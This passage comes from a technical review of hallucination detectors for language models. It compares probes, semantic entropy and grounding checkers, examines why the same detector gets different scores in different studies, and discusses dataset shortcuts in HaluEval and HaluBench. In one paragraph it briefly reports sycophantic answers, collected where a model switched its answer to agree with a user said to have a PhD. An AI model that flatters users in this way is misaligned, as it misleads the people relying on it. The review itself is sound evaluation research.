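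The mix of error types can also change which detector ranks higher. AUROC is computed over pairs of one hallucinated and one correct item, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each error type, weighted by that type's share of the errors. Suppose a sampling-based detector has an AUROC of 0.95 for scattered errors and 0.45 for stable ones. If 80% of the errors in a dataset are scattered, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85. If only 20% are scattered, it is 0.55. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 on both types would score 10 points lower on the first dataset and 20 points higher on the second.

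The results in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. Detectors trained on activations had a large advantage only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On that benchmark, semantic entropy scored 0.55 to 0.60 with four models, self-evaluation scored 0.44 to 0.64, and trained probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. On science questions, common-sense questions and fact-checking claims, self-evaluation with Qwen2-7B scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a simple classifier trained on the activations.

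However, the TruthfulQA comparison may exaggerate the weakness of semantic entropy. Cho and colleagues scored the dataset's correct and incorrect answers rather than answers the models wrote. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about a question. If the right and wrong answers to a question both get that question's entropy, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever the model knows.

It is also unclear whether probes find stable errors as easily in a model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They called a question "consistently incorrect" if the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples, and put questions with more than ten different answers in another category. They trained probes to recognize each category from the activations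 of a single answer. AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many answers but only 0.59 to 0.67 for consistently incorrect ones. This task is harder than telling wrong answers from right ones, because the probe must also separate one type of error from the others. Still, the result suggests that a repeated error leaves a weaker trace in the activations than a guess does.

When a model repeats the same error across samples, a detector can even rank wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a detector that measures how much activations vary across ten samples. It scored 0.82 on HaluBench and 0.27 on TruthfulQA, where myths the model stated confidently had low variance. Reversing the detector's output would raise the second score to 0.73, but a user without labels wouldn't know when to reverse it.

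Answer length matters as well. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* compared probes and uncertainty measures on short and long answers. The detectors scored individual names, dates and other entities, except in mathematics, where they scored the whole solution. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
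| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, beats the linear probe on TriviaQA but trails it by 19 points on HealthBench. A short answer usually makes one claim, so uncertainty about the wording is often uncertainty about the fact. In a long answer, the model has many choices about what to mention next, most of which have nothing to do with errors. This probably explains much of entropy's weaker result on HealthBench. A more compute-intensive probe, which also adjusts some of the model's weights, came first on all four datasets.

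### Text-based methods depend on the source and the wording

A grounding checker needs a source, so it can't be applied to a TruthfulQA question alone. Someone must first find a document, and the result then also depends on the quality of the search. If the source is false, such as a document that places the Olympics on Mars, the checker should pass an answer that repeats it. Passing that answer is correct on RAGTruth, which labels whether the source supports the answer, but counts as a miss on a dataset that labels factual errors.

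Even when there is a suitable source, performance depends on the task. *Grounding Probes* compared detectors on the three tasks in RAGTruth. LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks unsupported spans, scored 0.90 on descriptions of structured data, 0.86 on question answering and 0.75 on summaries. A probe on the activations of a separate model that reads the text scored 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84. LettuceDetect probably did worse on summaries because they rephrase the source so much that overlap in wording is of little use, whereas values in structured data are easy to compare with those in the response. Both detectors had been trained on RAGTruth. MiniCheck, a general-purpose grounding checker, scored only 0.49 to 0.61 on the individual tasks.

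An LLM judge that checks answers against a source also misses errors that come from the source itself. Without a source, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training, so it will mark an error as correct if it learned the same false claim as the target model.

Detectors that compare sentence embeddings can miss a wrong answer that resembles the right one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and training places texts with similar topics and wording close together, whether or not they are true. Marín argues that these detectors therefore can't tell "Sydney" from "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, because both are Australian cities and fit the question equally well. One non-expert wrote all the wrong answers in Marín's dataset. Asked what GROUP BY does in the database language SQL, this person described splitting a query across several machines, which uses much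 the same vocabulary as the right answer. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the same person described correcting protein folding. This answer borrowed words from another part of biology, so its embedding lies further from the correct one and the error is easier to detect. With only one writer, the dataset can't show how common each kind of mistake is.

### What a probe learns from its training data

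A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations. Training it means choosing a direction in activation space along which the correct and hallucinated examples differ. The two groups may also differ in other ways, and the probe can learn those differences instead.

A detector that does well on plain statements can fail badly on negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated statements of the same kind. Probes on layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on the plain statements, but their AUROC on the negated ones was close to 0, meaning that they rated almost every true statement as less likely to be true than almost every false one. They may have learned whether the things in a sentence belong together, which indicates truth in a plain statement but falsehood in a negated one. Probes on middle layers,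 trained on the same plain statements, handled negation well. A high score on the training task therefore doesn't show which layer will generalize.

Orgad and colleagues ran the broadest early test of transfer between datasets. Using four models, they trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because they counted any AUROC below 0.5 as if the scores had been reversed, so no result could fall below chance. The transferred probes also rarely did better than a simple score that needs no training, based on the model's output values for the tokens of the answer.

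The exceptions were mostly between tasks that require similar skills. Probes transferred among three datasets that test factual recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles), and among datasets that test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truthfulness in several skill-specific ways. Some results don't fit this pattern. For example, probes transferred better from TriviaQA to mathematics than in reverse.

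Cho and colleagues found similar failures and examined their cause. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model, on the science, common-sense and fact-checking datasets. On HaluEval they scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing. Yet a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99 there, so the activations did contain information that separates its right and wrong answers. The TruthfulQA probe was using the wrong direction. (A score of 0.99 on HaluEval may also owe something to the way ChatGPT phrased the wrong answers.)

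### Comparing the directions of probes

If probes are directions, the angle between two probes should predict whether they transfer to each other's datasets. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5 and that transfer succeeded only between aligned probes.

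However, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show that the ordinary cosine can be misleading. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Two probes can have very different weights in the directions that hardly vary and still rank the data almost identically. The solution is to weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

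$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose the data has two uncorrelated dimensions with variances of 25 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, so the probes seem to point in largely opposite directions. The weighted cosine is (25 − 4)/(25 + 4) = 0.72, because the probes agree on the high-variance dimension, which affects their scores far more. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

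This makes findings of "perpendicular" truth directions weaker evidence than they appear. But the measure needs a trained probe for each dataset, so it is more useful for explaining a failure to transfer than for helping someone who has no labels for the new data.

Ying and colleagues also found much better transfer than Orgad and colleagues did. They used five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. To collect these answers, the researchers told the model that a user with a PhD favoured a particular answer and kept the cases where the model changed its answer to agree. Transfer between the five kinds was probably good because short, tidy statements with clear labels resemble one another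 even when their topics differ. The sycophantic answers are wrong for a different reason, and testing only on factual statements would miss the problem.

### When transfer works

Training on several datasets helps. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on multiple datasets and tested them on one they had left out, the average rose from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B. All five instruction-tuned models improved, reaching between 0.73 and 0.91. The three GPT-2 models barely improved, but they were smaller and not instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered. Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all their types of statements and lies, and it did well on every type. Their result shows that a common direction exists, but Cho and colleagues provide better evidence about new data because they kept the test dataset out of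 training.

Probes can also transfer when the new task is close to the old one. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's solution would be correct, using either GSM8K (school mathematics problems) or the much harder OlympiadBench, and then tested it on the other dataset. In both directions, the transferred probe beat every baseline at choosing which problems to abandon, even with the threshold from the original dataset.

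Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In *Real-Time Detection*, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA when tested on TriviaQA's short answers. Probes trained only on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 behind the long-answer probes on long answers, however many training examples they had. Long answers contain many kinds of claims, so training on them may work like training on several datasets at once. The probes in the table above, trained on both long and short answers, scored 0.86 on HealthBench and 0.85 on MATH without training on either. The MATH result is more surprising because the probes' training labels concerned invented names, dates and citations.

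The choice of features may also help a detector transfer to other datasets. *TriLens* (2026) measures the uncertainty of the next-token predictions read from each layer. On four datasets, its average AUROC fell from 0.91 on the dataset used for training to 0.85 on the others. SAPLMA, which uses the activations themselves, fell from 0.78 to 0.68, and ICR Probe fell from 0.83 to 0.74. Uncertainty may have a more consistent meaning across datasets than raw activations do. *TriLens* introduces the best-scoring detector in this comparison, so the size of its advantage needs independent confirmation.

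Hussain and Kantarcioglu got much worse results when they trained their probe, DRIFT, on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. Only two of the 30 transfers scored above 0.60, and several to HaluBench were near 0.3. These figures probably overstate how badly DRIFT transfers, because the probes in this experiment also did poorly on the datasets they were trained on. The one trained on HaluEval scored 0.64 on HaluEval, compared with 0.96 in the main results.

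Even when a detector needs no training labels, its performance can depend on the dataset used to tune it. ReDeEP, which estimates how much a response relies on the source and how much on the model's stored knowledge, has settings that users adjust for each dataset. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tested it on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on given documents. ReDeEP scored 0.62 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.50, the same as guessing, with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

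For a particular application, suitable training examples can be more useful than a larger number of less suitable ones. *Grounding Probes* trained one set of probes on 15,090 RAGTruth responses with human labels and their sources. It trained another set on 100,000 to 429,000 question-answer pairs without sources, labelled automatically by comparing their wording with reference answers. On RAGTruth's test set, the probes trained on the smaller collection had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89, and those trained on the larger one had 0.64 to 0.72. Other differences between the probes accounted for part of the gap, but at least 0.08 remained after the largest of these was removed.

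A detector may not need many suitable examples, either. With Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.91 using 400 labelled answers, far fewer than the thousands per dataset in OpenHalDet. Their method measures whether a new answer's activations are closer to the average for correct answers or the average for incorrect ones. It is not yet known whether 400 labels would be enough for answers that a model writes freely.

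## Why do two studies give the same detector different scores on the same dataset?

SAPLMA has an AUROC of 0.78 on RAGTruth in OpenHalDet and 0.46 in *PARALLAX*. By the first figure, it is the second-best of 17 detector versions on answers based on retrieved documents. By the second, it is no better than guessing. The two studies use the same names for the detector and the dataset, but they differ at almost every step:

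| Step | Li and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight |
| Writer of the responses | The target model | Apparently other models |
| Labels | GPT-4o-mini's verdict on the response | RAGTruth's human annotations |
| Activations | Last layer, by default averaged over the answer | Last token, in a layer chosen by cross-validation |
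| Classifier | Neural network with two hidden layers | Logistic regression |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.46 |

### What separates 0.78 from 0.46

Part of the gap comes from how the two studies report AUROC. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report raw values, whereas Li and colleagues reverse the scores of any detector whose AUROC falls below 0.5. Under that rule, 0.46 would become 0.54, and the gap would shrink from 32 points to 24.

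Chance can't explain the rest. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use 500 RAGTruth responses and hold out a fifth for testing, which leaves about 31 responses of one class and 69 of the other. For a detector that guesses, the standard error of AUROC is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{31+69+1}{12\times 31\times 69}}\approx 0.063$$

Scores between 0.38 and 0.62 are therefore unremarkable. A score of 0.46 is not evidence that SAPLMA ranks the responses backwards, but 0.78 is far outside that range.

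The gap could come from the target models, since one has almost nine times as many parameters as the other, but a large gap can also arise with the same model. With the 70B model, Li and colleagues report a SAPLMA score of 0.80 on the HaluEval questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.54 for the same model on HaluEval, although they put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. Li and colleagues did not run the 70B model on RAGTruth. SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.76 there with their other three target models, so changing the model within their procedure never brought the score near 0.5.

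The writer of the responses is harder to pin down. Hussain and Kantarcioglu class RAGTruth as a dataset on which the model responds freely, but they take their labels from its expert annotators, who judged particular responses. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, describe nearly 18,000 responses from a range of language models, annotated by hand down to the word. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the writers as three sizes of Llama-2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and mentions a later extension with responses by Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.3-70B is not among them. If the labels fit the text, the 70B model must have been reading what other models wrote. (If it wrote new responses and the old labels stayed attached, the labels would say little about the text, and most detectors would score close to 0.5.)

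A probe faces a different problem when its model reads another model's text, because the errors may not fall where the reading model is uncertain. A language model computes the same activations for a given text whether it wrote the text or is only shown it. But suppose a model hasn't learned when a bridge opened and wrongly writes 1889. Its activations just before the date may reflect its uncertainty, and a probe can learn to recognize that. A second model reading the sentence may have learned the correct date, or the source may contain it. The second model's activations can then reflect a conflict between the text and the correct date, but not the first model's uncertainty. The error may be easier or harder to detect from the second model's activations than from the first's.

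Results from other studies suggest that the low score did not arise just because the model read the text instead of writing it. The probes in *Grounding Probes* also used a model that only read the text, yet they scored almost 0.9 on RAGTruth. They had about 15,000 training responses, compared with 400 for Hussain and Kantarcioglu, so the amount of training data may matter more than which model wrote the text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA needed only about 250 labelled examples on TruthfulQA, but their best detector on RAGTruth was still unstable with all 400. The low score is also odd because GPT-4 and Mistral-7B hallucinate at very different rates on RAGTruth, so if the 500 responses come from all six models, a probe could beat 0.5 just by recognizing which model wrote each response.

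The labels also measure different things. RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported words, so a single invented detail can make an otherwise good response count as hallucinated. GPT-4o-mini labeled each response as a whole and may not have counted such a detail. A probe trained and tested on GPT-4o-mini's labels could have an easier task than one that has to predict the annotators' labels.

Finally, the classifiers differ. Li and colleagues always use the last layer for SAPLMA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu choose a layer by testing candidates on parts of the training data, which should, if anything, help their version. The choice of layer can matter a lot. When they applied their own probe, DRIFT, to one layer at a time on HaluBench, AUROC rose from 0.74 at 20% of the model's depth to 0.90 at 85%.

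The two papers show that the models, labels and classifiers differ, and that the rule about score direction accounts for 8 points. We can't tell how much any other difference contributes, because neither study varied one while holding the rest fixed. Running both versions of SAPLMA on both sets of responses, with the same target model, would answer much of that question. I can only guess that training data and labels matter more than model size.

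The 0.46 figure also comes from a paper with some internal inconsistencies. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every detector scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39. They also list DRIFT's score on the medical dataset MedHallu as 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another, so even within one paper, naming the detector and dataset may not be enough to identify a score.

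### One name, different detectors

SAPLMA at least learns from hallucination labels in both studies. MIND and SEP (short for semantic entropy probe) do not, and their scores differ much more. These are the AUROCs on TruthfulQA, with Llama-3.3-70B as the target model in both studies:

| Detector | Training signal in Li and colleagues | AUROC | Training signal in Hussain and Kantarcioglu | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
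| SAPLMA | Hallucination labels | 0.81 | Hallucination labels | 0.75 |
| MIND | Hallucination labels | 0.83 | Pseudo-labels from entropy | 0.53 |
| SEP | Hallucination labels | 0.78 | Semantic entropy | 0.52 |

A pseudo-label is a label that a rule assigns without anyone checking the answer. Here the rule labels an answer as hallucinated if the model's entropy is above a threshold. A network trained on these labels learns to recognize uncertainty, which is a poor way to detect the myths in TruthfulQA that models repeat confidently.

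The two studies also use different TruthfulQA answers. Li and colleagues have the model write them, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the dataset's own correct and incorrect answers. This change applies to all three detectors, but SAPLMA's score drops only 6 points, while MIND's drops 30 and SEP's drops 26. The training signal is the most likely reason for the difference.

OpenHalDet's scores also suggest that its SEP detector differs from the original design. SEP was designed to approximate semantic entropy from a single response, without generating extra samples. On the 70B model's TruthfulQA answers, semantic entropy scores 0.57 and the detector called SEP scores 0.78. A good approximation would be unlikely to beat semantic entropy by 21 points. A reader who relies on the paper's overview table, which lists SEP and MIND under their original training signals, will credit the wrong methods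 for the detectors' scores.

They had a sensible reason for changing MIND, since its original procedure for making pseudo-labels was tied to its own data and did not carry over to code or tool use. But the result no longer describes a detector for people without labels, which was the purpose of MIND. SEP's results may have a similar problem. The compute table lists a version called SEP-SE that needs five extra samples per answer, as training on semantic entropy would. A probe trained on hallucination labels needs none, so the published speed and accuracy may belong to different detectors.

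Other detector names can also refer to different methods in the two papers. For HaloScope, Li and colleagues fit a classifier to pseudo-labels, which they create with a threshold chosen using the true training labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead compress the activations and measure how much information the compression loses. The two papers cite different sources for PRISM, so it isn't clear that both teams meant to test the same method.

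### Semantic entropy on TriviaQA

Semantic entropy needs no training, so it ought to be easier to reproduce. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) and OpenHalDet both tested it on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, and both used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* ran the model zero-shot, with only an instruction and the question, and few-shot, with five example questions and answers first.

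| Detector | OpenHalDet | *The Illusion of Progress*, zero-shot | *The Illusion of Progress*, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| LN-Entropy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| EigenScore | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Semantic entropy scores 12 points higher in the second column than in the first, while perplexity scores 12 points lower, so the second study is not just an easier test. The first study would lead a reader to choose perplexity, and the second semantic entropy. Both test sets contain well over a thousand answers, so gaps this large are not noise.

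The number of samples drawn per question can change a detector's score. Li and colleagues draw five, and Janiak and colleagues draw ten. Suppose the model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. The chance that all samples agree, which makes the entropy 0, is about 33% with five samples and 11% with ten. So with five samples, about a third of these uncertain questions get the same entropy as questions to which the model always gives the same answer. Ties are also more common with five samples because, if each sample counts equally, they can produce only seven different entropy values, compared with up to 42 for ten.

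However, SelfCheckGPT-NLI scored 0.92 in OpenHalDet with the same five samples. It has the advantage of also using the main answer, whereas semantic entropy uses only the samples, but the samples evidently contained useful information.

Li and colleagues replaced the usual entailment model, a version of DeBERTa, with a version of RoBERTa because DeBERTa would not run on their system. The change may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but it is probably not the main cause of the difference in scores. SelfCheckGPT-NLI used the same RoBERTa model, and lexical similarity, which needs no entailment model, scored only 0.76.

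Scores can differ because studies weight samples differently. Li and colleagues weight each sample by its probability under the target model. If two samples give different answers, with log-probabilities of −4 and −9, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the entropy is 0.04. With equal weights, it would be 0.69. If the log-probabilities are totals over whole answers, a longer answer will usually have a much lower one, so a single short sample can get most of the weight and hide the disagreement. The paper calls the log-probabilities "sequence-level" but doesn't make clear whether they are totals or averages per token, which a reader would need to know to reproduce the 0.71.

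**The prompt** can also change a detector's score. In *The Illusion of Progress*, adding five examples to the prompt raises LN-Entropy's score from 0.64 to 0.83 with the same model, dataset and judge. The model's accuracy hardly changes (71% without examples, 69% with them), so the gain doesn't come from a large change in the error rate. The example answers are very short, such as "Paris" and "Seven". They probably make the model's answers more uniform, so that less of the entropy comes from differences in phrasing. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so it should be less sensitive to phrasing, and it gains only 2 points.

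Janiak and colleagues ask for an answer "as briefly as possible" in both settings. The question-answering template in OpenHalDet has no such general instruction. Longer answers could make the samples harder to compare. That would fit the low scores (0.71 to 0.76) of all the OpenHalDet detectors that use only samples, but it wouldn't explain why perplexity does so much better there. No single cause seems to explain the whole table.

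### Temperature and refusals

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated samples are normally identical. Li and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues both sample at 1.0, but Li and colleagues also limit the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This removes some strange answers and perhaps some useful disagreement between samples.

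In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that they used a temperature of 0 for all generation, but several of their detectors need ten differing samples. With ten identical samples, SelfCheckGPT could measure only whether the response agrees with one repeated answer, and semantic entropy would always be 0. Their detector based on variation across samples did well on HaluBench, so some samples presumably varied. Until the temperature setting is clear, the study's near-chance scores for sampling-based detectors are weak evidence against those detectors.

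Studies also differ in how they treat refusals such as "I don't know", which are neither correct answers nor false claims. Li and colleagues leave them out, while Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. This makes little difference on TriviaQA, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 39 of 3,842 questions in the zero-shot setting, about 3.5% of the answers labelled as hallucinations. Because AUROC is a weighted average over types of error, leaving these refusals out could only change semantic entropy's score from 0.832 to between 0.826 and 0.862. The treatment of refusals therefore can't explain OpenHalDet's score of 0.71.

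Counting refusals as hallucinations could matter a great deal on SQuAD. In the few-shot setting, the same model refused 924 of 4,150 questions, which makes refusals 27% of the hallucinations. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.741. If it ranked every refusal above every correct answer, its AUROC on the remaining errors would be only 0.64. If it separated refusals from correct answers no better than chance, the figure would be 0.83. Either is possible, because entropy is 0 when the model refuses every time and high when it alternates between refusing and guessing.

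The prompt also affects refusals. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, adding the five examples raised refusals from 139 to 692 out of 3,610, and accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. Changing the prompt can therefore alter the answers, the labels and the detector's evidence all at once.

### What a paper needs to report

For someone else to compare a score with their own, a paper has to report at least the following:

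- **Responses:** which model wrote them, with what prompt and decoding settings, and whether the model that supplied the activations or probabilities was the same one.
- **Labels:** who or what assigned them, how verdicts on spans became verdicts on responses, and what happened to refusals.
- **Detector:** what it was trained on, which layer and tokens it used, how many samples it drew and how it weighted them, which auxiliary models it needed, and every departure from the original method.
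- **Scoring:** the number of hallucinated and correct test items, an interval for the AUROC, and whether the direction of the scores was fixed before testing.

Publishing each response with its label and detector score would be even better. Another group could then run its own SAPLMA on the same text and investigate a 32-point disagreement in an afternoon.

A shared procedure such as OpenHalDet removes many of these differences because it gives every detector the same responses and labels. But it also imposes settings that suit some methods better than others. Semantic entropy runs with five samples and a substitute entailment model. SAPLMA uses the last layer even if an earlier one would work better. SAR can weight individual tokens by relevance, but OpenHalDet runs a version that needs less compute and weights only whole samples. MIND and SEP, by contrast, receive labels that their original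 versions did not use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their versions of the detectors may not match the original configurations.

Using each method's published settings would not be fair either, because its developers may have tuned them on easier data or with a larger budget. A better compromise is to give every method the same validation data and the same number of settings to try, and to report both the original and tuned configurations. MIND would then have one row with hallucination labels and another with pseudo-labels, so that readers without labels could see which score applies to them.

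## Can a detector score well without detecting hallucinations?

A detector can score well without detecting hallucinations if the dataset contains a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was built. For example, if one writer produced all the false answers and another produced all the correct ones, a detector can score well by telling their styles apart.

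### When one model writes all the false answers

Suppose a dataset has four questions, each with a correct and a false answer. The correct answers come from a quiz book and have 1, 2, 2 and 4 words. A language model wrote the false ones, which have 3, 7, 8 and 10 words. There are 16 ways to pair a false answer with a correct one, and the false answer is longer in 15 of them. A program that only counts words and rates longer answers as more likely to be false therefore has an AUROC of 0.94.

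Now suppose the model answers eight new questions itself and gets four right. Its correct answers have 7, 8, 10 and 11 words, and its wrong ones have 6, 9, 9 and 12. The same program now gets 8 of 16 pairs right, an AUROC of 0.50. A detector that checks facts and has an AUROC of 0.80 on both datasets would rank below the word counter on the first dataset and far above it on the second. A shortcut can therefore change how detectors rank as well as raise their scores.

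The question-answering part of HaluEval closely resembles the first dataset. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took short correct answers from HotpotQA, had ChatGPT write two false answers to each question, and then had it choose the more plausible one. Their instruction allowed a false answer only about five words more than the correct one. ChatGPT evidently didn't keep to this, because Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found an average of 11.2 words for the false answers and 2.3 for the correct ones. (HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses to user queries, which people labelled. Those don't have this problem.)

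Namjoo and colleagues measured the shortcut with a simple classifier that uses six features of the answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and its number of distinct words. The classifier uses neither the question nor a source, so it cannot check facts. Its AUROC on HaluEval's questions is 0.973. With equal numbers of correct and false answers, an AUROC that high guarantees that some threshold gives at least 88% accuracy. When Li, Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge the same kind of answers, it was right only 63% of the time.

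### The argument in *PARALLAX*

Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that shortcuts explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. Their study covers 22 detection methods, six datasets and 12 language models, but they report results for 218 of the 1,584 possible combinations. They ran all 22 methods only with Llama-3.3-70B. With the other 11 models, they ran four methods on two datasets.

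They divide the datasets into two groups. For HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, the prompt contains prewritten answers. For RAGTruth and HaluBench, by their account, a model responds freely and the labels come afterwards. To measure the shortcut in each dataset, they use a control that compares the wording of the false answer with that of the reference answer:

$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

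TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word counts, with more weight on words that are rare in the dataset. The cosine similarity between two of these lists is 1 if the texts have identical wording and 0 if they have no words in common.

The control uses no model internals but reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, DRIFT, uses differences between the activations of several layers and scores 0.96. When they had the model write its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62. They conclude that the shortcut accounts for most of the original score.

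The table compares their control with two trained probes and with the six-feature classifier, which Namjoo and colleagues ran on some of the same datasets.

| Dataset | Comparison with reference | Six features of the answer | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | – | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.97 (HaluEval part only) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
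| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| RAGTruth | – | – | 0.47 | 0.46 |

### Problems with the control

The control uses the reference answer, which no detector has. If the reference is "Canberra", the correct answer has a similarity of 1 to it and the false answer "Sydney" has a similarity of 0. A method that compared every answer with the reference would get a nearly perfect AUROC on any dataset whose correct answers are the references, whether or not the dataset had a shortcut. Hussain and Kantarcioglu must have done something else, since most of their values are well below 1. But their formula gives one number for each pair of answers, and they don't explain how they got separate scores for the correct and false answers.

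The evidence that the answer alone reveals the label in HaluEval therefore comes from the six-feature classifier, which uses only the answer, and not from the 0.98. On MedHallu, the classifier scores 11 points higher than the control, so comparing answers with references can also understate a shortcut.

DRIFT's fall from 0.96 to 0.62 may be only partly due to the loss of the shortcut, because the new answers differ in other ways too. The model's own errors may be subtler than the ones ChatGPT invented, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't report how they labelled the new answers. DRIFT also scored only 0.64 on HaluEval in their transfer experiment, apparently with the original answers, so something other than losing the shortcut can evidently lower its score by about as much.

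Not every detector exploits an available shortcut. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods score 0.58 or less, including SAPLMA, which learns from labels like DRIFT. Hussain and Kantarcioglu still report that the control explains 81% of the variance in the methods' scores on the datasets with prewritten answers. This can't be true of all the scores in their main table, because the control has only one value per dataset. It can explain only differences between the datasets' averages, which make up about 5% of the variance in the 88 scores. The 81% may come from only some of the methods.

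They also conclude that RAGTruth is unsolved for detectors that use activations, which overlooks the scores of 0.39 and 0.78 in their own table. PRISM's 0.39 is within two standard errors of guessing. But the 0.78, from the detector that measures how activations vary across samples, is more than four standard errors above guessing and, if correct, contradicts their conclusion.

### HaluBench is mostly HaluEval

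The argument also depends on datasets without a shortcut, which show what detectors can do when they have to detect hallucinations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that their control scores about 0.50 on freely generated responses, but their table has no value for RAGTruth and lists 0.77 for HaluBench.

The way HaluBench was made probably explains this. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built it from existing datasets:

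| Part of HaluBench | Items | Source of the false answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 10,000 | ChatGPT, on request |
| DROP, FinanceBench, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | GPT-4o, by altering correct answers |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Language models responding normally |

Only 6% of HaluBench's items are responses that a model wrote in normal use, so Marín was right to group it with HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu were wrong to say that its answers were freely generated and that an automated judge labelled them. In DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA, an answer counts as hallucinated because GPT-4o altered it, while people labelled all the FinanceBench items. Annotators also checked a sample of 200 items from the four datasets and agreed with about 94% of the labels.

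The altered answers are probably much less affected by shortcuts. GPT-4o had to change the correct answer subtly, so both versions should be similar in length and style. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, written with the company that built HaluBench, mapped the answers by similarity of meaning. Correct and false answers formed separate clusters only in the part of HaluBench taken from HaluEval. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a map can miss a pattern that a trained classifier would find.

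The main positive result in *PARALLAX* is that DRIFT and SAPLMA both score 0.91 on HaluBench. The objection to DRIFT's score on HaluEval also applies here, since a random sample of 500 HaluBench items would include about 336 from HaluEval. In the transfer experiment, DRIFT's best score on a new dataset was 0.73, when Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained it on HaluEval and tested it on HaluBench. They call this transfer within the same group, although they had put the two datasets in different groups.

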